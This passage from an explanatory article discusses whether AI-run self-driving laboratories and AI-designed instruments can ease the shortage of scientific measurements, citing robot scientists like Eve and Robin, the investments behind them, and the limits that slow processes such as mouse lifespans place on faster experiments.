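Optimists expect AI to end the shortage of measurements too, by running laboratories and inventing instruments. King's second robot, Eve, screened possible drugs and used each set of results to choose the next compounds. It became the model for what researchers now call self-driving laboratories. Robin also chose drugs this way, but people carried out its experiments. King thinks the separate parts of science can already be automated and the main remaining problem is combining them. He supports the goal of building AI systems that make Nobel-quality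 discoveries by 2050 and says progress is ahead of schedule.

According to Google DeepMind, the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of such laboratories, and companies including Ginkgo Bioworks, Lila Sciences and Google DeepMind are also investing in them. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the robots so far mostly handle certain chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. DeBardeleben expects the robots to help most where laboratories can standardise samples, methods and instruments, and less with large facilities and field observations.

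New instruments can make a bigger difference than robots. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. Biologists could therefore afford to read DNA sequences instead of finding cleverer ways to guess them. If AI designs other instruments that improve as much, some fields that now lack data could soon have plenty.

These advances provide data faster but do not replace it. A robot that tests all 1,024 compounds overnight makes as many observations as a person who spends a year testing them. For many questions, it hardly matters whether scientists get data faster or need less of it, since the answer arrives just as soon. It does matter when the process under study is slow. A robotic laboratory might look after 10,000 mice at once, but mice live for two or three years, so a full test of whether a drug lengthens their lives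 would take that long too.
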